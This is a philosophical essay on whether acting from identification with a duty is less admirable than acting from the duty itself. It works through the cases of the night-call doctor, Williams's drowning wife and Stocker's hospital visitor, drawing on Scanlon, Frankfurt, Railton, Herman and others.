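# Is acting from identification with a duty less admirable than acting from the duty itself?

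## The question and the two readings of acting on one's identity

People can have different motives for doing their duty, which is what they ought to do whether or not they feel like it. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport may turn up at dawn simply because she promised. Or she may turn up because she sees herself as a person who keeps her word and staying in bed would go against that. Her friend catches the plane either way, but the second motive can look a little suspect because it brings the driver's idea of herself into a matter that concerned her friend. Ethicists have long argued about which motives do a person credit, and one question in that argument is whether acting from identification with a duty is less admirable than acting from the duty itself.

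Take a doctor who has worked all day and gone to bed exhausted. At two in the morning the phone rings. One of her own patients, an old woman who lives alone, has a high fever. The doctor gets up and goes. Any of four thoughts might have moved her:

- The patient needs help.
- I am her doctor, and I must go.
- Being a doctor who goes is who I am.
- If I stay home, I can no longer think of myself as a doctor.

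An onlooker could not tell which thought moved the doctor, because she drives the same road and gives the same treatment in each case. But the thoughts are about different things. A neighbour could also have thought of the patient's need. "I am her doctor" refers to a relation, and a duty that comes with it, that the neighbour does not have. When the doctor thinks "being a doctor who goes is who I am", she is thinking about the place of doctoring in her idea of herself, and the thought about staying home adds that doing so would threaten that idea.

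A person identifies with a duty when she regards having it and keeping it as part of who she is. Any property that she counts as part of who she is, such as being a parent, being a doctor or having a certain duty, is an identity property of hers. She acts from the duty itself when she does what it requires because she has the duty, with no further thought about herself as its bearer. ("Identity" here has nothing to do with the older puzzle of what makes someone the same person at seventy as at seven.)

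Philosophers disagree about how much identification requires. For Appiah (2001), in *The State and the Shaping of Identity*, identifying with a label L means "thinking of yourself as an L in ways that make a difference", for instance to your pride or to whom you help. Bilgrami's *Identity* sets a stricter standard. The person must value the property, endorse her valuing it, and want to keep living by it even if she stops valuing it. A doctor who identifies with her work in this sense wants to be someone who gets up for her patients even on a future night when she no longer cares, and she might join an on-call rota partly to hold herself to it. Many conscientious doctors don't identify with their work this strongly. Appiah points out in *Who am I?* that a person can have an identity and wear it lightly. A doctor who does so has the same duty to the woman with the fever.

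### Two ways to take "because I am a doctor"

In *The Ethics of Identity*, Appiah observes that people sometimes reason in the form "Because I am an L, I should do X." Scanlon (2018) gives examples in *Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status*. A thesis adviser can reason this way that he ought to read his student's paper closely, a brother that he ought to travel to see his sister when she falls ill, and a doctor that she ought to keep up with the side effects of medicines. Most people would find nothing vain in these ordinary thoughts.

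The "because", however, could refer to either of two motives. On the first-order reading, the person reasons "I have F, so I should do X", where F is the identity property, and F itself (being the patient's doctor) moves her. On the higher-order reading, she reasons "F is part of who I am, so I should do X", and a further fact (or supposed fact) about F moves her, its place in her identity.

The two readings can differ because having a property is not the same as defining oneself by it. *What makes me the person I am*, an essay on the properties that people would mention in answer to "Who am I?", gives two examples. A man who has lost the use of his legs may have no choice about that, but whether he defines himself by it can be up to him. Another man believes that being a family man is part of who he is. He has a family and is fond of them, but he is wrong about himself, because he always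 puts his career first and forgets his children's birthdays.

Duties seem to go with having a property, such as being a parent or a member of a family, whether or not one identifies with it. Skorupski, in *Identities and Reasons*, imagines a refugee settled in Britain whose cousin's son arrives asking for support. The refugee could say that he has started a new life and no longer thinks of himself as belonging to that extended family. Someone from the same culture might answer that "how you think of yourself is not really the point", because he is a member of the family and that gives him responsibilities. Skorupski is unsure whether unchosen membership does bind people in this way. The duty is clearer in the case of a parent. Heuer, in *Comment on T.M. Scanlon, ‘Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status’*, describes someone who stumbled into parenthood at a bad moment in her life. She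 has reasons to look after the child even if she ignores them or protests against them. If a duty can outlast a person's identification with it, identification was not what made it a duty.

Scanlon would add the condition that a role gives someone reasons only if she has good reason to be in the role and to stay in it. This is how he explains why being a Mafioso gives no one a reason to murder. Heuer and Raz reject the condition as a general rule. Raz remarks in *Comment on Scanlon on Identity* that nobody can have a reason to be someone's child. They disagree with Scanlon about when an identity property supplies a reason, but none of the three holds that a duty binds someone only once she regards it as part of who she is. Christine Korsgaard gives self-conception much more importance through what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her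 actions worth doing.

The identity property could be the duty itself, as when the doctor identifies with having a duty to look after this patient. On the first-order reading of Appiah's schema, the doctor then reasons, "Because I have a duty to look after her, I should go." This is acting from the duty, since having the property of having a duty is the same as having the duty. The two motives therefore have the same content, and it is hard to see how one could be less admirable than the other.

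The match is slightly looser for the broader property of being her doctor, since that property is the ground of the duty and "I am her doctor" names no particular action. Raz illustrates the general point with a teacher. Being a teacher does not by itself give him a reason to do anything in particular, but together with the fact that he is due to teach Descartes tomorrow, it gives him a reason to prepare some questions. Similarly, "I am her doctor" supports no particular action until the doctor adds that the patient is ill tonight. She then has a statement of why she must go, and she still has not thought about what sort of person she is. The word "I" does not change this, because the duty is hers and not the neighbour's, and she cannot state it without saying whose it is.

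On the higher-order reading, the doctor does have a thought about what sort of person she is, and the charge against identification starts from that thought. The thought can be defended as a good reason for acting. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011) argues that someone who identifies with a role has a weighty reason to keep its duties, because by keeping them she achieves meaning and self-determination. Even if this is right, it is a further question whether this reason should be what motivates the doctor. Scanlon allows that commitment to a worthy project, such as opposing discrimination or protecting homes from a flood, can give meaning to a life, but thinks that taking this as one's primary reason for joining in "would be too self-regarding". Bernard Williams calls a consideration that makes a motive worse by its presence "one thought too many", and a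 critic of the doctor will say that "it is who I am" is such a thought. This criticism does not apply on the first-order reading, because there the doctor has no such thought.

### Identification in the background

A third possibility is that the doctor's identification with her duty affects what she does without being what moves her. It is then a background condition, which explains or limits what does move her. Similarly, knowing French explains why someone laughs at a joke in French, but she is laughing at the joke. The doctor's identification explains why the thought "I am her doctor" gets her to the car at once, when a colleague with the same duty would lie there arguing with himself for ten minutes.

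*What makes me the person I am* contains an account of identity on which this would be the normal case. On that account, a property F usually counts as part of a person's identity because the premise "I have F" lies near the foundation or the centre of her practical reasoning, so that many of her other reasons depend on it. Identifying with being a doctor is then largely a matter of giving "I am her doctor" a lot of weight. The separate premise "being a doctor is part of who I am" may never come up.

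Dorsey (2016), in *The Normative Significance of Self*, proposes something similar about reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an act. Dorsey borrows a case from Sartre in which a young man must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who would despair without him. He commits himself to being the devoted son. According to Dorsey, this commitment doesn't create a new reason to stay, but it strengthens for him the reason his mother's welfare already gave. This claim is about what the young man ought to do and doesn't settle what he thinks about when he acts. But it shows how a fact about the self could make a difference without being what he acts for.

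Identification could also limit which other motives a person acts on. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, discusses a distinction some Kantians draw between primary and secondary motives. A primary motive is the sort of consideration that a person would cite to explain her act, that helps to cause the act, and that usually figures in her deliberation. A secondary motive only restricts which primary motives she will act on. In Isserow's example, Beth helps her friend John move house out of friendship, but she would not do so if a disaster nearby called for her medical skills. Friendship is her primary motive and duty is her secondary one. Isserow doubts that duty in this role can support a good theory of when acts deserve credit, but the distinction is still useful for describing identification. The doctor might be moved by her patient's need night after night, and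 notice what being a doctor means to her only when someone offers her money to stay away.

Identification in the background need not be conscious. Placencia (2010) points out that some people identify with a social status without knowing it, and that others discover it late. Someone who doesn't know she identifies with a status can hardly be telling herself "it is who I am" when she acts.

This makes it risky to infer a motive from what people say. If the doctor's husband asks at breakfast why she always goes, and she answers "It's just who I am", she may be reporting the thought that moved her. She may instead be explaining, with some hindsight, why the call moves her, or she may only mean that she is the woman's doctor and the question is silly. The relevant motive is the one she had at two in the morning, and it may have combined several thoughts.

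### What "less admirable" might mean

If the higher-order thought did move her, the complaint that this was less admirable could be about the act, her character or the reliability of the motive. An argument for one of these complaints may not support the others.

The complaint about the act is that the doctor earned less credit for going to the patient. Philosophers call this credit moral worth. As Isserow explains, an act can be right without reflecting well on the person who does it, and it has moral worth only when she does the right thing for the right reasons. If the doctor goes purely for the call-out fee, she does the right thing and the patient is no worse off, but few people would praise her for it. Philosophers disagree about which motives give an act moral worth. Many Kantians require a concern for duty, while their critics think compassion can be enough.

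A doctor's character is what she is like over the years, and one night is weak evidence of it. An excellent doctor might for once be so tired that her patient's fever doesn't move her, and rely on the thought of who she is to get herself to visit. Even if she deserves less credit for that visit, it would be odd to think worse of her as a person. It would be different if she never visited anyone without first thinking about what kind of person she is.

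Reliability concerns what the motive would lead her to do in other circumstances. Suppose the doctor is tired enough to get a dose wrong, and a rested colleague lives next door to the patient. The doctor's duty is then to hand the case over. The thought "I am her doctor" gives her every reason to ring the colleague, whereas "being a doctor who goes is who I am" inclines her to go herself. But on a night when the patient has been rude for months and the duty feels faint, the doctor's sense of who she is may get her to go when nothing else would. Which kind of night is more common is partly a question of fact that imagined examples can't settle.

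A motive can be reliable without deserving credit. A large enough fee, for example, would get most doctors out of bed at night. But reliability still matters to credit because, as Isserow notes, most philosophers give a person credit for a right act only if more than luck connects her motive with the act's rightness. A motive that often leads people to act wrongly may therefore deserve less credit even when it leads them to act rightly. How much less depends on what "more than luck" requires, which philosophers disagree about.

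## One thought too many in the rescue of a drowning wife

The phrase "one thought too many" comes from an argument about a rescue at sea. In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), Charles Fried defended a strict principle of impartiality, on which nobody may favour a person just because she is that person. But suppose a man can save one of two people in equal danger, without risk or sacrifice, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it would be absurd to insist that he treat them equally, perhaps by flipping a coin, so he had to explain why the man may choose his wife. On Callcut's account, Fried reasoned that impartiality gives no reason to prefer either person, so a chance fact can break the tie. The rescuer's marriage to one of them is such a fact, and relying on it is no more unfair than a lottery, since the stranger's spouse could as easily have been the rescuer.

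Bernard Williams replied in "Persons, Character and Morality", an essay in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981). He was struck that Fried saw a question here at all. For Williams, the fact that the woman was the man's wife already explains the choice and should silence comment. He suspected that philosophers wanted a moral principle to legitimate the man's preference. Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, quotes Williams's objection that the man's wife, for one, might have hoped that his motivating thought, "fully spelled out", would be that it was his wife, without the further thought that "in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife".

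The surplus thought is a general one about what is permitted in situations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* emphasises the generality. Williams rejected the view that every particular obligation must be an instance of a general one, and someone puzzled about why this man should rescue his wife will learn little from hearing that husbands in general should. The wife would probably mind the thought about permission more, because a husband who needed permission to save her might not have come if he had failed to find it.

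### What is wrong with the extra thought

One complaint is that the husband has no time to consider whether saving his wife is permissible. But this counts against every thought he might have. Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, wondered why the man should need to think even that she is his wife. He put the correct number of thoughts at zero. The man sees what is happening and jumps in. Smyth adds that a moral theory need not require anyone to consult it in an emergency. A tennis player who consciously applied the theory of tennis during a match would probably lose, so she trains until she goes to the net without thinking. Nor would more time resolve the complaint. Smyth imagines giving the husband sixty seconds to decide, and expects him to spend them in anguish, still feeling that he must save her because she is his wife. His wife could still object if he spent the minute checking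 that he was allowed to save her.

Williams's words "fully spelled out" suggest that his complaint was about the husband's motive. A motive can include considerations a person never consciously thinks about, and not every thought he has while acting is part of his motive. A philosopher who has taught this case for twenty years might remember Williams's sentence as he swims without being a worse husband for it. The case is different if the permission to save her is part of why he swims. Isserow describes a husband who sees his wife drowning but acts only after he has convinced himself that saving her is permissible.

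Philosophers disagree about how far the husband's motive should exclude other thoughts. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore, who thinks the fact that she is his wife should drive everything else from the husband's mind, and Raja Halwani, who replies that this "sounds terrible". Halwani accepts that the thought of his drowning wife should motivate the husband, but not that it should drive out all his other thoughts. That seems right, because the husband should still notice if he is about to jump on top of a child.

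Susan Wolf, whose later paper on the case is also called "One Thought Too Many", finds fault with the terms of the husband's commitment to his wife rather than with his thoughts at the moment of rescue. Suppose he dives in purely because his wife is drowning, but tells her that evening that he would of course have left her there if preferring her had turned out to be wrong. As Isserow summarises Wolf's view, someone who commits himself to helping those he loves only if it is permissible has compromised the relationship, because he is willing to forsake them whenever morality requires it. This fault would exist even if his wife never needed rescuing. *The Variety of Values*, a review of Wolf's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives part of the reasoning behind this view. If morality overrides everything else, people lose the freedom to live rewarding lives and become less inclined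 to respect morality.

Wolf's complaint is harder to accept than the one about motive, because the condition also protects other people. If the husband could save his wife only by throwing two strangers out of a lifeboat, most of us would want his commitment to have a limit. Isserow grants that Wolf may be right about what makes relationships good and life meaningful, but doubts that this bears on moral worth, since it would be odd if a concern for morality were enough to deprive an act of moral credit.

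### Whether the thought should be about marriage

Williams assumed that "it was his wife" was the right thought for the husband to have. Frankfurt (2009), in *The Reasons of Love*, is sympathetic to Williams but thinks the example is imprecise. The wife might detest her husband and have repeatedly tried to murder him, or theirs might be a marriage of convenience between two people who have not been in a room together since a two-minute wedding thirty years ago. In either case, the legal tie alone does not make it obvious that he should save her without further thought.

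Frankfurt therefore stipulates that the man loves one of the two people and not the other. The loved one's need for help is then already his reason to save her. Part of loving someone is treating her interests as reasons to act. If her distress gave him no stronger reason to act than a stranger's would, he would not love her.

His wife's need moves the man to jump in. His love explains why her need moves him so strongly, but "I love her" is not part of his reason, and it would be strange for him to consider his love before jumping in.

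### Fitting a moral theory into the husband's life

Smyth thinks Williams worried too much about what the husband thinks during the rescue, and was wrong to write as though no theory should try to legitimate the husband's preference. A theorist can reasonably try to say why this man is a good husband. On Smyth's reading, the objection works only against theories whose explanation the husband could not live with. Smyth distinguishes the justification problem, which is why the husband is right to save his wife, from the integration problem, which is how the answer could fit into an actual person's practical life.

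In Smyth's sense, a theory is integrated with an activity only if the final ends it specifies are the same as, or very similar to, at least one of the main considerations that people can reasonably have in mind when they do what it recommends. The theory of tennis easily meets this condition, because a player learns to go to the net in order to win, and she also wants to win when she goes to the net in a match.

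Smyth argues that Kantian theories fail this test. Kant's categorical imperative asks whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. A principle of giving special care to loved ones in dire situations passes, so the husband may save his wife. But a principle of staying impartial in those situations also passes, so the categorical imperative does not require him to save her. To give him a positive reason, Kantians such as Robert Louden turn to indirect duties, which are duties to do what helps one fulfill one's other duties. People with loving relationships are better at avoiding lies, theft and murder, so they ought to form such relationships. Smyth pictures the husband thinking this over after the stranger's funeral, with his wife safe at home. When he jumped in, saving her seemed to matter in itself. According to the theory, his love for her is valuable because it makes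 him better at his other duties. He now has two accounts of why he was right and no way to tell which should have authority.

W. D. Ross's theory does better on this test. Ross held that people have basic duties, not derived from anything further, to those with whom they have certain relationships, such as spouses, children and friends. A husband who feels that he owes his wife more than he owes a stranger already thinks much as Ross does. So the thought of a duty need not conflict with what the husband feels, though it does when the duty is owed for the sake of something other than his wife.

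### Duty as a limit on love

Barbara Herman replies to Williams that duty can guide the husband without being his reason for diving in. It can be a secondary motive, just as a shopper's wish to save money rules out some coats but isn't the reason for buying one. The husband acts out of love, and his sense of duty means only that he would not have dived in if that had been wrong. Marcia Baron defends this kind of limit by arguing that personal attachments give people moral blind spots.

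Herman came to think that this did not fully answer the critics, who want the husband's love to have moral value of its own. "Toleration is not enough," she wrote, as quoted in *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009). In her later account, a person's moral concerns shape his other desires as they develop. A man who treasures his marriage may want a better job, but he does not seriously consider jobs with constant travel. Similarly, a decent man's love for his wife develops along with an understanding that he cannot favour her in every context, and he can buy her an anniversary present without thinking twice. The 2009 paper finds this psychologically plausible but argues that the account still gives love no moral endorsement. It says that Kantians need indirect arguments for that endorsement, and that these need not alienate the husband from his love, though Smyth thinks they would.

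Isserow raises doubts about two models of duty as a secondary motive. In the first, duty is a filter, and Beth helps her friend John move house only if she judges that this is right or permissible. John could complain that her help still depends on her conscience. Isserow grants that he may have lost something, but she denies that the filter deprives Beth's help of all moral worth. She instead rejects the claim that an act must pass through a filter to have moral worth. Parents who make great sacrifices for a child often don't ask whether the sacrifices are permissible, and they still seem to deserve credit. So do children who are kind before they have much grasp of moral concepts.

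On the other model, a sense of duty stays dormant until something looks wrong. Philip Pettit's example is someone who would help a friend move apartments without a second thought, but wouldn't help move a body. This model keeps the extra thought out of an ordinary rescue, but Isserow worries that it makes duty irrelevant to the credit the rescuer deserves. She imagines a student, Don, who does none of the work on a joint project and then assures his partner that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Don gets no credit for that, and a sense of duty that stays dormant throughout the rescue shouldn't get any either. Requiring a sense of duty that would reliably step in when needed would also exclude too many people. Someone who holds a stranger's baby on a station platform deserves credit even if she might have refused had she been wearing a Gucci blouse.

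Isserow leans towards a pluralist view, on which either a concern for duty or a direct concern for the person can give an act moral worth. An act done from duty may then deserve credit, even if the same act done from love would deserve more. If so, having one thought too many is a matter of degree. A husband who checks that he is permitted to save his wife before doing so is less admirable than one who saves her without checking, but much more admirable than one who saves her for selfish reasons.

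### From permission to identity

Now suppose the husband thinks about who he is, rather than about permission or car keys. He might have any of three thoughts that are easy to confuse: "she is my wife", "a husband must save his wife" and "being her husband is who I am".

The wife in Williams's example hopes that her husband's motivating thought is "She is my wife." On the first-order reading of identification, that thought is also what moves him, so someone who acts from identification in this sense does not have one thought too many by Williams's standard. Frankfurt would prefer the husband to think of her need, but that corrects Williams's example and does not support the charge against identification.

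"A husband must save his wife" is a thought about duty, and it does not suggest that he was looking for permission to save her. But it is general, and his wife might find it a little chilly, as though he would have done the same for any woman he had married. "I must save her" avoids this, and Williams had no objection to that kind of "must". As Smyth explains, Williams thought that people with deep attachments experience practical necessity, a sense that they simply have to act, and he considered this central to having a character at all. So the drowning wife is a poor argument against acting from duty in general, though it counts against a husband who needs a rule before he will act.

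"Being her husband is who I am" neither asks for permission nor appeals to a rule. Williams's objection therefore does not transfer to it directly. If the thought is surplus, the reason must be that it is about the wrong person. The wife hoped that her husband would be thinking of her, and here she appears only as part of a description of him. She would have different grounds for minding the two thoughts. If he checked for permission, she could wonder whether he might have stayed on deck. If he was thinking about who he is, she could be fairly sure that he would come, but she could wonder whether he came for her. (Williams had a separate name, moral self-indulgence, for acting out of concern for one's own virtue or self-image.)

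She could not be entirely sure that he would come, however. Suppose he decided last month to leave her and already thinks of himself as single, but has not told her. "She is my wife" is still true, and any duty that comes with marriage still binds him, but he can no longer tell himself that being her husband is who he is. If that thought was what would have moved him to save her, he may not come.

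This resembles Wolf's complaint about conditional commitment, with the husband's self-conception in the place of morality. But a commitment can depend on something without being made conditional on it. In the lecture, Frankfurt says that a beloved's interests are important to a lover only because he loves her, though to him they seem important in themselves. He would stop caring if he stopped loving her, but he has not made that a condition of caring. Likewise, the husband might not jump in if being her husband meant nothing to him. His wife could hardly resent that fact about how people work, but she could resent his saying by the fire that he will rescue her for as long as it suits his idea of himself.

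Williams must have thought that identity was relevant to the rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that its real justification has everything to do with the wife's place in her husband's life. This comes close to the claim that being her husband is part of who he is. It would be puzzling if the consideration that justified the rescue also spoiled it whenever the husband thought of it. The puzzle goes away if he acts because she is in danger, and her place in his life explains why her danger is such a weighty reason for him.

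Smyth's test also applies here. Suppose the husband later reflects that his wife's danger mattered so much to him because their marriage is central to who he is. This fits what he felt on deck. But if he takes the point of the rescue to be the meaning and self-determination that *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* appeals to, he faces the same mismatch as Smyth's Kantian. The point of the rescue is then a benefit to himself, though he wanted to get his wife out of the water.

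### Identification without the thought

Duty escapes the charge, so far as it does, by serving as a background limit. Identification is not mainly a limit, so it would usually have to escape in another way. Isserow distinguishes a secondary motive from a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Identification in Bilgrami's strict sense is closer to a second-order desire, since the husband wants to go on being someone who cares for his wife. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love* explains that Frankfurt has a similar view, on which caring about something involves being committed to one's own desires concerning it. A husband with such a commitment doesn't have to check anything before he acts on his love.

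If he did use his identity as a filter, it would be a worse filter than duty. Baron defended the moral filter because it catches the blind spots that attachments produce. Seeing himself as a devoted husband will not stop a man from pushing a stranger's child off a raft to make room for his wife, and may well encourage him. An identity filter could also block things he ought to do. A man who thinks of himself as too proud to beg might not plead with the crew for a rope.

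Identification could also be a backup motive. It would move the husband only if his love were not enough, as might happen if the water looked very cold or the couple had quarrelled at breakfast. In an ordinary rescue it would earn him no credit, for the same reason that Don earned none, but it would not reduce his credit either. His concern for his wife would have moved him, so he would deserve as much credit as a husband who has never thought about his identity.

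Frankfurt's account of love gives identity a more active role than this. In the lecture he holds that the necessities of love consist of the structures of the will that most particularly define who a person is. On this view, the husband's identity plays a part in every rescue, because it makes his wife's distress matter so much to him. He still doesn't need to think about his identity, so he does not have one thought too many.

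The case cannot easily show whether the thought of one's identity is worse than the thought of one's duty, because the man loves his wife and both thoughts can look cold next to love. Frankfurt's marriage of convenience removes the love. Suppose that husband is on deck, he last saw his wife thirty years ago, and the marriage gives him a duty to save her first, which Frankfurt might not accept. If he saves her because she is his wife, she can hardly complain that a warmer thought was missing. If he saves her because he is a man who honours his marriage, she may be just as glad to see him. But he would have lost this second reason if he had come to think of the wedding as a formality, while he would still have had the first, because she would still have been his wife.

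## Visiting a sick friend from duty or from friendship

People expect more of their friends than a wife in a marriage of convenience can expect of her husband, who may do his duty and not much else. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, imagines a patient who is bored and restless while recovering from a long illness. Smith has crossed the whole town to cheer her up, and not for the first time. She decides that he is a true friend and thanks him so warmly that he protests that he always tries to do his duty. At first she thinks he is politely sparing her the burden of gratitude, but as they talk, it becomes clear that he meant it literally. He came because he thought it was his duty, perhaps as a Christian or a communist, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

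Stocker concludes that the visit lacks, among other things, moral merit. Smith had the wrong sort of motive, one external to the patient. The "schizophrenia" in the title is a split between what moves a person and what she thinks justifies her actions or gives them value. Stocker argues that modern ethical theories make this split hard to avoid. Someone who takes her motives directly from such a theory excludes herself from love and friendship, while someone who cares about her friends for their own sake has motives that the theory leaves out.

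### What the patient has lost

Stocker accepts that, whatever their motive, people can do many worthwhile things well, such as feeding the sick. If Smith had been bringing the patient soup, she might not have cared why. But although his visits gave her company, she had valued them as a sign that he cared about her. Fix, in *The Moral in Intimacy*, compares this sort of discovery with learning that a friend helped you for the sake of his reputation. You would reconsider the whole friendship, and might feel that he needn't have bothered. The patient will probably reconsider Smith's earlier visits too.

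Stocker explains the loss by considering an egoist who takes up love for the pleasure it brings. The egoist can have the long conversations and good dinners, but the other person matters to him only through her effects on him, so anything else with the same effects would do as well. Smith isn't an egoist, but he could also replace the patient with someone else. If the man in the next bed were lonelier and easier to cheer up, Smith would have at least as good a reason to sit with him.

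Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that Stocker objects to the impersonality of Smith's reason, not to coldness, and that he later denies that acting for a friend's sake requires warmth or spontaneity. A gruff man who schedules the visit for Thursday and does the crossword by the bed may still have come entirely for his friend's sake.

### Three visitors

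Suppose the patient has two other visitors. Jones comes because she is his friend, and Brown comes because he sees himself as a good friend. If none of the three mentions his motive, she may enjoy their visits equally.

If Jones counts being her friend as part of who he is, then he is acting on an identity property in the first-order way. Asked why he came, he would say that she is his friend and she is ill. This seems a better motive than Smith's duty, because friendship is a relation to her in particular, and the man in the next bed could not take her place. Friendship does give Jones duties, but it also gives him reasons that are not duties, such as wanting to know how she is. Being her friend can therefore move him to visit without a duty, whereas the doctor's identity led to getting out of bed by way of one.

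However, Jones does not earn this credit by identifying with the friendship. Another friend, who had never wondered whether the friendship was part of who he was, could visit for the same reason and deserve as much credit. The comparison shows that an identity property can be a better motive than a duty, but not that regarding the property as part of oneself improves the motive.

Brown is thinking about himself. In Fix's metaphor, a person who acts from self-interest looks into himself, the dutiful person (as the critics see him) looks up to the moral law, and a friend looks over to you. Brown looks at least partly into himself. Stocker objects that someone who aims at love in general, or even at love in general as this person exemplifies it, misses the person he is supposed to love. This applies to Brown too, because he aims at being a good friend and the patient is this week's opportunity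 to be one. If he had two friends in hospital and time for one visit, his motive would give him no reason to prefer either.

It is harder to say whether Brown's motive is worse than Smith's. Like the husband who already thinks of himself as single, Brown might stay away if his idea of himself changed, and he may also be close to moral self-indulgence. But Brown's purpose requires a friend, whereas Smith could do his duty as a Christian by cheering up a stranger. Trying to be a good friend also gives Brown reason to pay attention to her. A good friend remembers that she can't stand lilies, so Brown may be thinking about her by the time he reaches the flower shop. Brown's motive is therefore worse than Jones's, but it is clearly worse than Smith's only if Smith has a duty to her in particular.

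### Caring for someone on principle

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton describes a friend with this more personal kind of duty. Helen has supported her oldest friend, Lisa, through months of depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it and that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her. She adds that they agreed long ago to stick together, and that some day she will probably ask the same of Lisa. These reasons apply only to Lisa, who did those things for Helen and made that agreement with her. Yet Railton would not be surprised if Lisa found the reply distant, "even chilling". A duty to this particular friend is a better motive than Smith's, but it still lacks something.

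Helen also asks, "What else are friends for?" She seems to identify with being a friend in roughly the sense Michael Hardimon describes in "Role Obligations" (1994). On his account, a person who identifies with a social role sees herself as someone for whom its norms function as reasons. A nurse who identifies with her job treats the norm that nurses look in on their patients at night as a reason to do so, and not just as something her manager might check. Hardimon requires less than Bilgrami does, because the nurse need not want to stay bound by the norm if she stops valuing it. His account is also close to the first-order reading, because she can act on the norm without thinking about her identity.

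Hardimon was writing about institutional roles, and he rejected the usual view that people acquire a role's obligations by agreeing to take on the role. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) defends a version of that view against him. Whoever is right, Hardimon's kind of identification suits a nurse better than a friend. Most patients would be glad to have a nurse who treats the norms of nursing as reasons, but less glad of a friend who came because the norms of friendship call for a visit.

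Railton's other example doesn't mention duty. John seems a model husband to Anne, and when a friend remarks on how well he looks after her, he replies that he has always thought people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so. He says he knows Anne better than anyone else, so he knows best what she needs. He is also so fond of her that helping her is no great burden, and he thinks marriage would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love.

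Anne might be hurt to hear John's answer, even though he is neither selfish nor pleased with himself and his principle is decent. Railton suggests she would want "It's my wife" or "It's Anne" to play "an unmediated role" in it. Instead, Anne matters to John because he is well placed to help her, and his affection matters because it makes helping her easy.

A man asked why he is good to his wife may be embarrassed and reach for a platitude. Railton rules this out by stipulating that John really sees things this way and that it is a settled part of his character. In real life, a wife in Anne's position should probably first consider whether her husband was just reaching for a platitude.

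John's principle comes between him and Anne much as Brown's self-image comes between Brown and the patient, even though the principle isn't about John. So Brown needs to treat the patient's illness as a reason in its own right. It would not be enough for him to think about a principle instead of himself.

Brown could do that and still have his idea of himself. Railton points out that a husband can act for his wife's sake while knowing that the marriage makes him happy, and even that he would consider leaving if it no longer did. He is committed to her as such if, among other things, she gives him reasons that do not depend on his other concerns, though he may also have reasons that do. If Brown came because the patient was ill, and also because he wanted to be a good friend, she would have little to complain about.

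### When identification is part of the duty

Associative duties are duties to family, friends and others with whom we have a special relationship. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *The Identity-Enactment Account of Associative Duties*, argues that the strongest of these are duties to protect or promote someone's welfare by adopting and enacting a practical identity in which she features prominently. On this account, some people can legitimately demand a prominent place in our mental lives because that place gives them protection and intimacy.

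Suppose a father who lives apart from his daughter pays for whatever she needs, calls her every Sunday at six and goes to all her school concerts, which his secretary puts in his calendar, but never thinks about her the rest of the time. It would be hard to name anything he has failed to do for her, but she has a complaint, and Bazargan-Forward's account explains it. She is entitled to be one of the people nearest and dearest to him. She is also less safe because she isn't, since a father who is just getting through the call may miss signs of trouble that he would notice if he had her in mind.

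If this account is right, the father cannot do his whole duty without identifying with being her father, even if he does everything else from duty alone. This is a further reason to think poorly of Smith's motive, provided that the patient is close enough to him for his duty to include such identification. She may not be, since few people could keep a prominent place in their minds for everyone they would visit in hospital.

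The father also cannot escape this duty by losing interest in his daughter. He has a duty to adopt the identity, so he is failing in that duty if he has never adopted it.

The father could not fulfil his duty to his daughter by thinking about his own identity. If she complains and he spends the next week reflecting on what a devoted father he is, he will have thought mostly about himself and still little about her. In the same way, a student cannot pay attention to a lecture by thinking about how attentive she is. To enact the identity, the father has to think about his daughter, for instance about her cough or the friend who has stopped coming round, and he may do this best when he isn't thinking about himself at all.

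Adopting the identity may be different. For the first few weeks, the thought "I'm her father, and I'm going to start behaving like it" may be what gets him to ring her. The thought is about himself, but it is hard to fault because it helps him start thinking about her. She would have reason to mind if he still needed it ten years later.

Stocker might object that this father's life is split, since her legitimate demand justifies his attachment but his motive is love. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, faced a similar objection. According to an obituary of Stocker by the Australian Academy of the Humanities, many utilitarians replied to him that their theory sets a standard for actions and need not supply the motive for each one. A utilitarian could then visit a friend out of friendship. Stocker answered that the friendship would bring such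 a person serious inner disharmony. He also imagined an egoist who learns to care about others because caring is pleasant, and who needs a sort of mental alarm clock to remind him now and then to check whether he is getting the pleasure.

The father's split is much narrower than the egoist's. His duty and his love both concern his daughter's welfare, so he has no separate goal to check on. Woodcock thinks even the wider split is a psychological burden people can bear, but doesn't prove the theories wrong.

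### Respect for a claim as concern for the person

Smith may also be a poor representative of duty. Fix defends a Kantian view on which the motive of duty is to respect another person as separate from you, with an equal say in what you do together. On this view, duty shapes affection itself, much as a decent man's moral concerns shape his love for his wife in Barbara Herman's later account. Jones's wish to see the patient should then be a wish to see her if she wants visitors. A friend who loved her dearly but lacked this respect might visit at eight in the morning when she wanted to sleep.

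Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, also connects duty with attention to the other person. She objects to the idea that a duty is finished once the required act is performed. One of her examples is a dentist who warns the patient that something will hurt a little and asks her to say if it hurts too much. A careful but silent dentist would cause the same pain, but the dentist who talks gives the patient a say throughout and attends to her as well as to her pain. A hospital visitor who understood duty this way would ask the patient whether she wanted to talk about her illness or something else, and would notice when she was tired. If Smith came because he thought she had a claim on him after weeks alone in hospital, his respect for that claim was a form of concern for her.

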